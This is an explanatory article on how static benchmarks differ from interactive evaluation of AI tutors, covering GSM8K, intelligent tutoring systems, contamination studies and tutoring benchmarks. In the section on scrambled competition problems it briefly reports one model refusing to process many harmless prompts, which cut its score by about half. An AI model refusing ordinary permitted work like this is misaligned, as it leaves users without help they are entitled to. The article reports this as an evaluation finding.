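# Static benchmarks and interactive evaluation of AI tutors and other adaptive agents

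## What a fixed test measures and what a tutor does

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers usually test a model's ability in areas such as mathematics or law by giving it a set of questions to which they already have the answers. In this kind of test, called a static benchmark, every model gets the same questions, the scorer compares each response with a reference answer or a rubric, and the model's responses don't affect which question comes next.

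Unlike on a fixed test, a tutor and a student respond to each other, so a poor remark by the tutor changes the situation it faces next. To test a model at this, researchers need an interactive evaluation, in which the model's actions change the states it meets and the feedback it receives. Intelligent tutoring systems (ITSs), which date from the late 1960s, are much older than language models. They follow a student's work step by step, give feedback and hints, and choose problems for the student. Researchers now use these systems to test language models and other agents that must respond to what someone else does next.

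### How a static benchmark produces a score

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, shows the usual procedure. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues hired people to write about 8,500 problems and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one example, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, 72.

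Other workers then solved every problem from scratch, and the team fixed or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. A further check of a smaller sample still found disagreements on 1.7 percent of problems, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that about this share contain serious errors or ambiguities. A difference of a point or two between very high scores is therefore weak evidence about arithmetic ability.

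Cobbe and colleagues scored a model by having it write out one solution per problem and checking whether the final number was right. Each problem comes with a worked solution by a human writer, but the model's own steps are not scored. Writing them out still affects accuracy, which fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when the team trained one of their smaller models to give only the answer. They also acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

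Final-answer scoring is a sensible trade-off for many purposes because it takes little work, anyone can repeat it, and laboratories can compare results without coordinating.

### One equation, line by line

Take the equation 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16. A student might solve it like this:

| Step | Line the student writes | What the student needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3(2x + 4) = 18 | Add 2 to both sides to undo the subtraction |
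| 2 | 2x + 4 = 6 | Divide both sides by 3 |
| 3 | 2x = 2 | Subtract 4 from both sides |
| 4 | x = 1 | Divide both sides by 2 |

Each line is a step, meaning one action toward a solution. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn (2006) counts a line of algebra as a step but not a click on "Save" or "Help", because the click does not itself contribute to the solution. The right-hand column lists knowledge components, which are the skills, facts or principles that the steps require. A computer has to infer these from the steps it observes.

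The designer has some choice in how finely to split that knowledge. Steps 2 and 4 both involve division, and a designer could treat them as one component, or as two if they think a number in front of a bracket is harder to deal with. VanLehn gives rounding as an example. A designer who wants the tutor to catch and explain rounding errors has to represent rounding separately, but if they think students should find such errors themselves, they can leave it out and have the tutor reply that something is wrong.

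Suppose the student gets the first line right and then writes 6x + 4 = 18. Multiplying out the bracket is a good idea, but the student has multiplied only the first term. The line should be 6x + 12 = 18. If nobody intervenes, the student will go on to 6x = 14 and finish with x = 7/3.

If a language model had produced this working on a static benchmark, the scorer would have compared 7/3 with 1 and given it a zero. A slip in the last line or a blank page would also have received a zero, while a model that found x = 1 by trying small whole numbers would have received full marks. Because the benchmark has no student in it, the score doesn't measure how the model would respond to someone else writing 6x + 4 = 18.

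A tutor looking at that line has to decide whether it is wrong or only unexpected, and whether to speak now or let the student reach the awkward 7/3 and wonder about it. A tutor who speaks now could mark the line as wrong, point at the 4, or suggest dividing by 3 instead. Dividing by 3 leads to the answer, but the student would have to abandon their own plan, and it doesn't correct the misunderstanding about brackets. The tutor also has to judge whether the mistake came from carelessness or a gap in knowledge, because the choice of the next problem depends on it.

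Whether a step is wrong depends on the purpose of the lesson. VanLehn calls a step incorrect if the tutor should comment on it given its current teaching goals. Instructors at two US Air Force bases disagreed about which steps Sherlock, a tutor for electronics troubleshooting, should count as correct, because one group cared more about time and the other about the cost of spare parts. Similarly, the line 6x + 12 = 18 is true and leads to the answer just as quickly, but a teacher whose lesson is about dividing both sides might still want the tutor to comment on it.

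### Three parts and two loops

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) divides this work among its components. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025), a paper on running AI agents inside existing tutoring systems, lists three: an interface, a tutor model and a student model.

The interface is what the student sees and types into. For our equation, it might show four empty boxes, one for each line. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues note in *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2009) that tutors typically lay out the intermediate steps this way to make the student's thinking visible. The boxes are also scaffolding, which is support fitted to what the student can do now and withdrawn as the student improves. A stronger student might get a single blank space and have to decide what the steps are.

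The tutor model specifies which next steps are acceptable in a given state. Some models consist of rules that can solve the problem as a competent student would, and others of constraints that every correct solution must satisfy. The tutors that Aleven and colleagues describe use a graph of solution paths, which an author records by solving the problem in the interface. For our equation, the graph would fork after the first line into 2x + 4 = 6 and 6x + 12 = 18, and both branches would end at x = 1. An author who has seen students make the error 6x + 4 = 18 in their homework could add a branch for it, with a message about the second term.

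The student model keeps a running estimate of which knowledge components the student has mastered. Many systems compute it with a statistical method called Bayesian knowledge tracing.

VanLehn describes a tutoring system's behaviour as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and mainly chooses the next one. The inner loop runs once per step, in which the tutor may offer a hint, the student acts, and the tutor gives feedback. Inner loops commonly mark steps as right or wrong, explain particular errors, give hints, assess the student's knowledge and review the finished solution, though few systems do all of this in the same way or at the same time.

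Outer loops vary just as much. The simplest let the student pick problems from a menu or assign them in a fixed order. Others keep the student on a unit until the student masters it. The most elaborate of the common designs matches problems to the student model, and might select one that needs many components the student already has and just two the student lacks. In our example, the inner loop deals with 6x + 4 = 18, and the outer loop then determines whether the next equation should also have a bracket.

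VanLehn does not count a system without an inner loop as an ITS. A program that sets a problem, collects the answer, marks it and moves on belongs to an older category, computer-aided instruction. Final-answer benchmarks have the same structure, with the model in the student's place, so GSM8K cannot measure anything a tutor does in the inner loop.

### Solver, tutor and student

A language model can take any of three roles in these tests, and a result from one does not transfer automatically to another.

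As a solver, the model receives 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 and has to return x = 1. As a tutor, it receives the equation and the student's work so far, including the incorrect line 6x + 4 = 18, and has to judge that line, give a hint or demonstrate a correct next step. As a student, it works through problems while something else tutors it, and researchers want to know whether it makes the mistakes that real students make and stops making them at a similar rate. A simulated student may therefore be right to write 6x + 4 = 18, and a model that never makes mistakes simulates a student poorly, however well it solves equations.

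In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models as both solvers and tutors. As solvers, the models gave the right final answer 85.5 percent of the time on 110 college algebra problems from an intelligent tutoring system. For the tutor test, human evaluators played students and asked each model for guidance on 30 problems, with an instruction not to give the answer away. Two reviewers rated 90 percent of the 150 conversations as good tutoring, on a rubric that included clarity, feedback and encouragement, but found only 56.6 percent free of errors.

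The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, so these figures are dated. They are also hard to compare, because a single false statement makes a whole conversation count as incorrect, whereas a solver is graded only on its final answer. The fall from 85.5 to 56.6 percent therefore does not prove that the models were worse at tutoring than at solving. But nobody could have told from the solving score how often a student would encounter a mistake.

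A test of an AI tutor can be static or interactive. A researcher could stop a tutoring session at the point where 6x + 4 = 18 appears, collect replies from a hundred models and grade them against a rubric. That would be a static benchmark of tutoring. The test would be interactive only if the student's next line depended on what the model said.

### Why tutoring systems serve as the comparison

One reason to measure language models against intelligent tutoring systems (ITSs) is that people have learned from ITSs in controlled experiments. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) tabulates the results of VanLehn's 2011 review of such experiments. Compared with no tutoring, human tutors raised test scores by 0.79 standard deviations, systems that tutor each step by 0.76, and systems that respond only to final answers by 0.31. Systems that discuss the reasoning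 behind each step raised scores by 0.40, which is evidence against the view that finer interaction always teaches more. VanLehn interprets the results as showing that the benefit rises as tutoring moves from answers to steps and then levels off.

Most of this evidence is indirect because it compares results from different experiments. Only two results in the table compare step-based with answer-based tutoring directly, with an average advantage of 0.40 for step-based tutoring. Ten compare human tutors directly with step-based systems, and the human tutors are 0.21 ahead. It is fair to summarize the table as showing that step-based systems are "about as good as a human tutor", if "about" allows for that difference.

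Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 50 evaluations that compared such systems with conventional teaching. The median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile, and the tutored group did better in 46 of the 50. But the gain depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 standard deviations in evaluations that used locally developed tests and 0.13 in those that used standardized ones.

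Other reviewers have been less impressed. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, looked only at school mathematics and found no harm and perhaps a small benefit. Kulik and Fletcher think much of the disagreement arises from how well the tests match what the tutors teach. They point to an early algebra tutor whose students gained 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardized multiple-choice ones. A sceptic could reply that a test written around a tutor's curriculum will always overstate the tutor's benefit. Either way, the evidence is strongest for the skills these systems are designed to teach, which are also the skills on which researchers compare them with language models.

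Another reason is that the tutor model already contains the acceptable next steps for each state, so a researcher can automatically grade another agent's response to that state. This works only where experts can anticipate the steps. In VanLehn's example, an ITS can check an essay on why the sky is blue for the necessary physics, but it could help with little beyond the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular.

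Anticipating the steps also takes a lot of work. Aleven and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of instruction. They estimate 50 to 100 hours for projects that used their own authoring tools, but warn that all such figures are rough because projects differ in staff, subject and quality. Weitekamp and colleagues imagine a designer who has studied how students learn a topic and built a good interface, and would like to prompt a language model to act as the tutor model instead of programming one. For our equation, the language model would then have to accept 6x + 12 = 18 without a branch drawn in advance, and explain what is wrong with 6x + 4 = 18 without a prewritten message.

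## Why scores on fixed questions can mislead about interactive performance

A designer who wants a language model to do the tutor model's job has to choose which model to use, and scores on fixed questions are the easiest figures to find. These scores can mislead even when every question is sound, because a tutor's actions affect which situations it has to deal with. Individual benchmarks also have faults, some of which better questions would fix.

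### Two kinds of average

A static score is an average over inputs that somebody chose in advance. Call them x₁ to xₙ. Let π stand for the model's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and let g be the mark for a reply. The score is

(1/n) × [g(x₁, π(x₁)) + g(x₂, π(x₂)) + … + g(xₙ, π(xₙ))]

Another model would give different replies, but it would face the same n inputs.

An interactive score is an average over trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and feedback in one run. Suppose a tutor starts in state s₁ and takes action a₁, and the student's response produces state s₂. The probability of a whole trajectory is

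P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

π(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that the tutor takes action a₁ in state s₁, and P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) is the probability that the student's response leads to s₂. The score is the average mark across all trajectories, weighted by each trajectory's probability. Those probabilities depend on π, so changing the tutor also changes the situations it is tested on.

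Two tutors can score the same on a static test but perform differently with live students. Suppose a plain-spoken tutor and a wordy one both reply well 95 percent of the time when the student is following and 60 percent of the time when the student is lost. If a fifth of the test prompts show a lost student, both tutors score 88 percent. Suppose also that in live use, the plain-spoken tutor's students are lost in a tenth of the exchanges, while the wordy tutor's students are lost in half of them because they often misread replies that a marker would accept. The plain-spoken tutor then replies well 91.5 percent of the time and the wordy one 77.5 percent. Marking the fixed prompts more carefully would not reveal this difference, because the two tutors do equally well on them.

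### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Over twenty steps, the chance is about 36 percent. With 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten in a row right rises to about 90 percent.

Errors accumulate over a conversation, which may help explain why Gupta and colleagues found only 56.6 percent of tutoring conversations free of errors. A tutor with 94.5 percent accuracy per reply, which many developers would be pleased with on a static benchmark, would produce about that result if each conversation contained ten independent replies.

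Errors are rarely independent in practice, so a calculation that assumes they are can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain problems. For example, a model that makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 10 percent of the steps in the other half averages 95 percent accuracy per step. It completes 67 percent of ten-step problems without a mistake, compared with the 60 percent predicted by assuming independent errors.

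The calculation is too optimistic when earlier text makes later steps harder. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated competition problems in a single prompt and marked only the last one. Accuracy on that problem fell for every open-weight (downloadable) model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters. Commercial models held up better, though the team tested them only with four problems in a row. In some of the open models, the researchers also measured attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. While these models worked on the last problem, their middle and later layers still gave 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. A long tutoring conversation also accumulates earlier work, although more of it is relevant.

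A student's mistake can also confuse a model. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compared models on seven math tutoring tasks. In one, the model solves a word problem. In another, it must find the right answer after reading a conversation in which a student proposed a wrong one. GPT-4o scored 0.90 on the first task and 0.84 on the second, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.91 to 0.19. The two models' solving scores did not predict this difference. Confusion may not account for all of Llama's drop, because the tasks don't use identical sets of problems and a model that chats with the student may never state a number.

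Feedback can improve interactive performance by giving an agent a chance to correct its errors. If a model that errs on 5 percent of steps notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective accuracy is 99 percent per step, and it completes ten steps without an uncorrected error about 90 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that models reached the right final answer in 88.6 percent of tutoring conversations, compared with 85.5 percent when solving problems from a single prompt. The researchers think the back-and-forth let the models refine their answers, but the evidence is weak because the conversations covered 30 problems and the solving test covered 110.

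A tutor's mistakes are also harder to undo than those of many other agents. A program that edits a file can reverse the edit. If a tutor tells a student that 6x + 4 = 18 is correct and later retracts it, the student may already have learned the wrong rule for brackets.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The gap between 88.6 percent correct final answers and 56.6 percent error-free conversations also shows how much a final-answer score can miss. Reviewers recorded six cases in which the final answer was right but some steps were wrong, four in which the model reached a wrong conclusion and refused to accept a student's correct answer, and three in which it marked a correct step as wrong. An error like this may not lower a final-answer score, but a student may act on it.

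The gap between solving problems and tutoring without errors varied between models. GPT-4o solved 97.3 percent of the algebra problems, and about 75 percent of its tutoring conversations were free of errors. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini solved 91.8 percent, but only half of its conversations were free of errors. The models are hard to rank much more finely than that because the two reviewers disagreed. One passed 22 of o1-preview's 30 conversations, and the other passed 15.

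### Leaked questions and altered ones

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which may include popular test questions and their answers. A model can then get a question right by recalling the answer. Researchers call this contamination, and one way to look for it is to change the questions without changing the reasoning they require.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the range for the new versions, as one would expect if the models had seen the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 8B, however, the overall drop was negligible.

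The team's most striking result came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent, and the researchers concluded that models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

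That conclusion was too broad. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the comparison between original and new versions on 20 of the open models. They did not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those models. The use of memorised patterns was the best explanation they could find for only two models.

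The re-evaluation used only 100 original questions, so a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. It also left out OpenAI's models, all newer models and the questions with irrelevant clauses. The 2024 result is best read as evidence of contamination in some small models and of a more general weakness in handling distracting details.

Some newer models are much harder to distract. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems to increasing degrees. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98 percent of the originals right. It scored at least 0.96 on a measure that gives heavily altered questions more weight, whether the changes were paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, padding or irrelevant sentences.

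The right response to a question with an impossible premise is to point out the problem, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did so only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Usually they did the arithmetic and returned a number. They were far better at noticing missing information, which they did 92 to 95 percent of the time. Another language model graded these replies without a human check, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. It matters for tutoring because students do ask confused questions, and a tutor that calculates an answer to one confirms the student's misunderstanding.

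Golikov and colleagues tested models on harder problems, from a competition for strong American high-school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to unscramble it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open models. It fell by 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to process many of the prompts. These results are weak evidence about contamination, since a model that had memorised an answer could still use it after unscrambling the question. But they show that it is no longer safe to assume the leading models are as fragile as models were in 2024.

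### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark can also become too easy. o4-mini scores 98 percent on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, which leaves almost no room to improve, especially since Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 1.7 percent of the questions are faulty. Two models with scores this high could differ greatly on harder work, and the benchmark would not show it.

This problem, called saturation, is separate from contamination. A test made of new questions can be saturated if they are easy, and models can still score low on a test that has leaked. Macina and colleagues describe GSM8K-style problem solving as both saturated and contaminated, but they keep it in their benchmark as a rough indicator of subject knowledge alongside the tutoring scores.

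### Solving is not teaching

A model's score on solving problems could be a poor guide to its tutoring even if it has never seen the questions, gets every step right and has room to improve, because a tutor, unlike a solver, often should not finish the problem. In testing terms, the benchmark has low construct validity for tutoring, meaning that it measures something other than tutoring ability.

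Macina and colleagues tested this directly. Besides solving problems, their tasks include finding the first mistake in a student's solution and writing the teacher's next reply. They trained a small model to score those replies, with guiding questions and hints scoring higher than replies that give away part of the solution. On 482 pairs not used in training, it scored an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84 percent of the time. A tutor's scaffolding score is how often the model scores the tutor's reply above a human teacher's.

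| Model | Solving | Finding the mistake | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (Google, built for teaching) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (built for mathematics) | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| SocraticLM 7B (Qwen2.5-Math, retrained for tutoring) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The smallest model in the table is the worst at solving problems but ties for the best scaffolding score. Qwen2.5-Math solves problems nearly as well as GPT-4o, but the scoring model almost never rates its replies above a teacher's.

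Macina and colleagues describe solving and teaching as a trade-off. SocraticLM's results give this some support, since it gained 0.33 in scaffolding and lost 0.15 in solving compared with the model it came from. But LearnLM scores at or near the top on every measure. Across all eight models in the study, the correlation between solving and scaffolding is about -0.06, which suggests that the two are unrelated in this small group. Retraining a small model for one skill may damage the other, but a model that solves problems well is not necessarily bad at teaching.

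A low scaffolding score may also reflect default behavior that better instructions can change. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a detailed description of good tutoring, its score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, while Qwen2.5-Math's rose only from 0.06 to 0.07. The scores therefore depend on both the model and its prompt.

Conversation length also mattered. When the average conversation before the reply grew from about three turns to nearly six, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 0.63 to 0.49, while LearnLM's held steady. Benchmarks made of short snippets may therefore overstate the performance of general-purpose models. No conversation in this benchmark is longer than ten turns.

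### Grading a single tutoring reply

An obvious remedy is to write fixed questions about teaching. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) collected 192 partial conversations about mathematics, each ending with a student's mistake or confusion. Seven language models wrote the tutor's next reply. Trained annotators then judged all 1,596 replies, including the original human ones, on eight dimensions. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each standard.

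| What the reply should do | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Expert human tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that there is a mistake | 94 | 94 | 76 |
| Point to where it is | 84 | 84 | 63 |
| Avoid revealing the final answer | 53 | 81 | 91 |
| Give correct and relevant guidance | 76 | 77 | 67 |
| Make clear what to do next | 46 | 74 | 76 |
| Fit what the student has said | 90 | 92 | 79 |
| Sound encouraging | 38 | 16 | 92 |
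| Sound human | 90 | 91 | 88 |

This is much more useful to a designer than a solving score. GPT-4 nearly always identifies the mistake, but it gives away the answer 47 percent of the time. For the student who wrote 6x + 4 = 18, such a reply might correctly point out the missing 12 and then go on to solve for x = 1.

The human scores depend heavily on the choice of standards. An expert who asks "What does the 3 multiply?" has probably noticed the error, but an annotator might not count the question as recognising a mistake. The annotators also did not need teaching experience. The table is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 understands students' mistakes better than expert tutors do.

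*TutorBench*, a larger test that Srinivasa, Che and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,490 prompts in six science and mathematics subjects. Of these, 828 include an image, such as a photograph of handwritten work. The model has to clear up a student's follow-up question, assess a solution or give a hint. DeepTutor, a tutoring system from 2026, has a different test of the same name.

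Subject experts wrote a separate list of pass-or-fail criteria for each prompt. In one example, a student is partway through calculating a standard deviation, and the model has to give a hint. Explaining why the last step is a square root earns 5 points, clear formatting earns 1, and revealing the answer, 2.74, loses 5. Claude Sonnet 4 applies the criteria, and the program converts the weighted result to a score out of 100.

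How reliably a language model can do this marking seems to depend on the set-up. Maurya and colleagues tested two smaller models as judges and found that most of their ratings correlated negatively with human ones. On a sample of 250 TutorBench prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of three human raters more closely than the median human expert did. A stronger judge probably helped, and narrow criteria probably did too, because it is easier to check whether a reply contains the number 2.74 than whether it offers good guidance.

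GPT-4 made the next step clear in 46 percent of its replies in Maurya and colleagues' test, and about half of its conversations in Gupta and colleagues' study contained an error. These published results don't support the claim by Srinivasa and colleagues that GPT-4 gets nearly perfect scores on both tests, which they use partly to justify their own test.

To stay difficult, TutorBench includes only prompts on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50 percent. Low scores are therefore partly a result of this selection. The best original score, 55.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, does not mean that the model fails at nearly half of ordinary tutoring.

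In late November 2026, Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.55, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still third, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 52.99. This order is surprising because the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models to select difficult prompts, which should have put it at a disadvantage. Evidently, progress on other tasks doesn't automatically carry over to this one. The leaderboard had no OpenAI model newer than March 2026, so it doesn't show how the latest ones would do.

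These tests are an important improvement on final-answer scoring because they examine what the model says to a student, but the student never answers. Two replies to 6x + 4 = 18 might both point to the bracket, withhold the answer and sound friendly. After one reply, the student might write 6x + 12 = 18. After the other, the student might ignore the hint and carry on to 6x = 14. A grader who sees only the tutor's replies would give both the same mark. The tutor also never has to deal with the results of its own earlier remarks, because other people wrote the earlier conversation.

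A fixed standard may also reward the same behaviour in every situation. Maurya and colleagues always prefer a reply that withholds the answer because, they argue, most of their conversations stop early in a student's attempt. For Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), experienced teachers instead marked moments in real tutoring sessions and judged whether each called for more support or a harder push. Seven recent models tended to help too much when told only to tutor well. TutorBench partly avoids the problem of a fixed standard because its experts can write different criteria for each prompt, but a model still gets only one reply in which to show its judgement.

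Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they rate individual replies, not the effect of a conversation on learning. This limitation is common in the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 34 reported a later result for the learner or the task.

### What fixed questions do well

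Cheap, repeatable tests are still useful. Macina and colleagues point out that human ratings of a few current models are expensive and go out of date when new models appear. A fixed set of prompts with an automatic scorer can test a new model the day it is released.

Exact repetition also lets researchers correct mistakes. Długosz and colleagues could challenge the 2024 conclusions about GSM-Symbolic because they had the same questions and could run the same models. Researchers can't return a class of students to the state they were in two years ago. Even with a simulated student, two tutors would soon be in different situations, and it would be harder to tell whether one did better because of its replies or because of the path the student took.

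Holding the questions constant also makes it easier to explain a drop in score, which is rarely as clear in an interactive evaluation. Długosz and colleagues found that phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, did worse on the new versions of the questions. The difference disappeared when they asked the model to write a short program and had a computer do the calculations. This suggests that the model could set up the problems but had trouble calculating with larger numbers.

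Solving scores predict some parts of tutoring. Across the eight models that Macina and colleagues tested, the correlation between solving problems and finding a student's mistake was about 0.72, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate. In Gupta and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was the best solver and had the most error-free conversations, while GPT-4 was last on both. This makes sense, since a tutor who can't solve a problem will struggle to judge a student's work on it. A solving score is a reasonable first check on whether a model's statements will be true, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will let students do some of the work themselves.

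Macina and colleagues recommend using their benchmark to decide which models are worth testing in a study with people, and they do not offer it as a replacement for that study.

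## Step feedback and hints

A final-answer benchmark needs one reference answer per question, but a tutor model has to respond sensibly to any line a student might write while working toward the answer, and supply a next step when the student asks for a hint.

### How a tutor model judges a line

Aleven and colleagues call an author's recorded graph of solution paths a behaviour graph, and the tutors that use one example-tracing tutors. Each node is a state of the problem, and each link is an action that takes the student from one state to another. For 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16, an author might record these links:

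| Current state | Line the student writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 | 3(2x + 4) = 18 | Go to B |
| B: 3(2x + 4) = 18 | 2x + 4 = 6 | Go to C |
| B | 6x + 12 = 18 | Go to D |
| B | 6x + 4 = 18 | Known error, stay at B |
| C: 2x + 4 = 6 | 2x = 2 | Go to E |
| D: 6x + 12 = 18 | 6x = 6 | Go to F |
| E: 2x = 2, or F: 6x = 6 | x = 1 | Solved |

Suppose a student at B writes 6x + 12 = 18. The tutor finds that line among the links from B, marks it correct and moves to D. If the student instead writes 6x + 4 = 18, the tutor shows the author's message about the second term and stays at B until the student enters an acceptable line.

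A graph this literal would be annoying to use. If a student at B multiplies out the bracket mentally and correctly writes 6x = 6, the tutor would reject the line because the only link to it starts at D. Weitekamp and colleagues list several ways to loosen a graph. Tutor authors can make steps optional, allow a group of steps in any order, and attach short programs that accept variants such as 12 + 6x = 18. When a line fits more than one recorded path, the tutor can keep track of several interpretations.

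Some correct steps will still be missing. For example, a student could begin by multiplying out the bracket and write 6x + 12 - 2 = 16, which has no link from A. VanLehn describes three policies for a step that a tutor doesn't recognise. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor treats it as wrong, on the assumption that its designers have covered every correct step. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, treats it as right because students sometimes find correct solutions that nobody anticipated. The third policy is to tell the student that the tutor doesn't recognise the step. An evaluator who uses a tutor model as an answer key also adopts its policy. If the tutor rejects unfamiliar steps, a language model that correctly accepts 6x + 12 - 2 = 16 will lose marks.

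A model-tracing tutor reduces such gaps by using general rules instead of recorded paths. It applies its rules to the current line and looks for the student's next line among the results. One rule might let a student replace a(bx + c) with abx + ac. With a = 3, b = 2 and c = 4, the rule turns the original equation into 6x + 12 - 2 = 16, so the tutor accepts that line even though nobody recorded it. Designers can also add faulty rules, such as one that replaces a(bx + c) with abx + c. Here that rule produces 6x + 4, and if the student's line matches the result, the tutor can identify the likely mistake. Aleven and colleagues consider model-tracing tutors more flexible than example-tracing ones, but building them takes sophisticated AI programming. People who can't program can still record the graph for an example-tracing tutor.

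A constraint-based tutor checks a student's work against a list of requirements instead of a set solution path. Each requirement has its own message. One might be that when a bracket is removed, the number in front of it has multiplied every term inside. Another might be that each new line has the same solution as the line before. If a student rewrites 3(2x + 4) = 18 as 6x + 4 = 18, the new line fails both requirements. The 3 hasn't multiplied the 4, and x = 1, which solves the first equation, makes the left side of the second equal 10. The tutor accepts any line that meets every requirement, however unusual the student's method. But the requirements don't specify a next step, so the designer needs another source for hints.

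### Optimal, roundabout and wrong steps

A line can be correct without being a good move. A student at 2x + 4 = 6 is two steps from the answer and might write any of these:

| Next line | Judgement | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 2x = 2 | Optimal | 1 |
| 2x - 2 = 0 | Valid but roundabout | 2 |
| 2x = 10 | Wrong | Cannot reach x = 1 by valid steps |

The student who writes 2x - 2 = 0 has subtracted 6 from both sides, perhaps out of habit from solving quadratics. The step is valid but brings the student no closer to the answer.

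Let d(s) be the smallest number of steps from state s to the solution. A step from s to s′ is optimal if it is valid and d(s′) = d(s) - 1. It is roundabout if it is valid but d does not fall, and wrong if no valid rule produces it. Designers will usually want a tutor to confirm an optimal step, correct a wrong one, and give credit for a roundabout one while perhaps mentioning a shorter way. In practice, they often settle for two categories. Andes, a physics tutor, colours right steps green and wrong ones red. According to VanLehn, the instructors considered yellow for equations that are true but unnecessary, then decided to keep the feedback simple.

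Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested whether language models can tell these three kinds of step apart. They used propositional logic proofs, in which a student starts from premises and applies rules of inference to reach a conclusion. From "if A then C" and "A", for example, the student may infer C. The team took 516 partly finished proofs, covering 32 problems, from the records of a logic tutor at a large US university. For each problem, they built a graph of the steps that 15 inference rules allow. The graph also records the rule and the earlier statements that justify each step, so a true statement with the wrong justification counts as incorrect.

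The records didn't include the students' reasoning, so language models played the students. Each of seven models proposed and justified a next step for all 516 proofs. Acting as a tutor, the model then labelled the step as optimal, roundabout or incorrect and wrote a few sentences of feedback. It did this under three conditions:

- As a Peer, it received the expert's next step.
- As a Teacher, it also received the rule and the statements behind that step.
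- As a Judge, it received everything the Teacher had, plus the Peer's feedback.

This produced 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback. The researchers scored the labels with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the steps that deserve a label and rarely gives that label to others. The models scored 0.94 to 0.99 on optimal steps, 0 to 0.76 on roundabout steps, and 0.04 to 0.55 on incorrect steps.

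The error rates show more clearly what went wrong. The table gives the percentage of each kind of step that a model accepted as valid.

| Model | Roundabout steps accepted | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 29 |
| o3 | 60 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 69 |
| Mistral Large | 74 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 6 |

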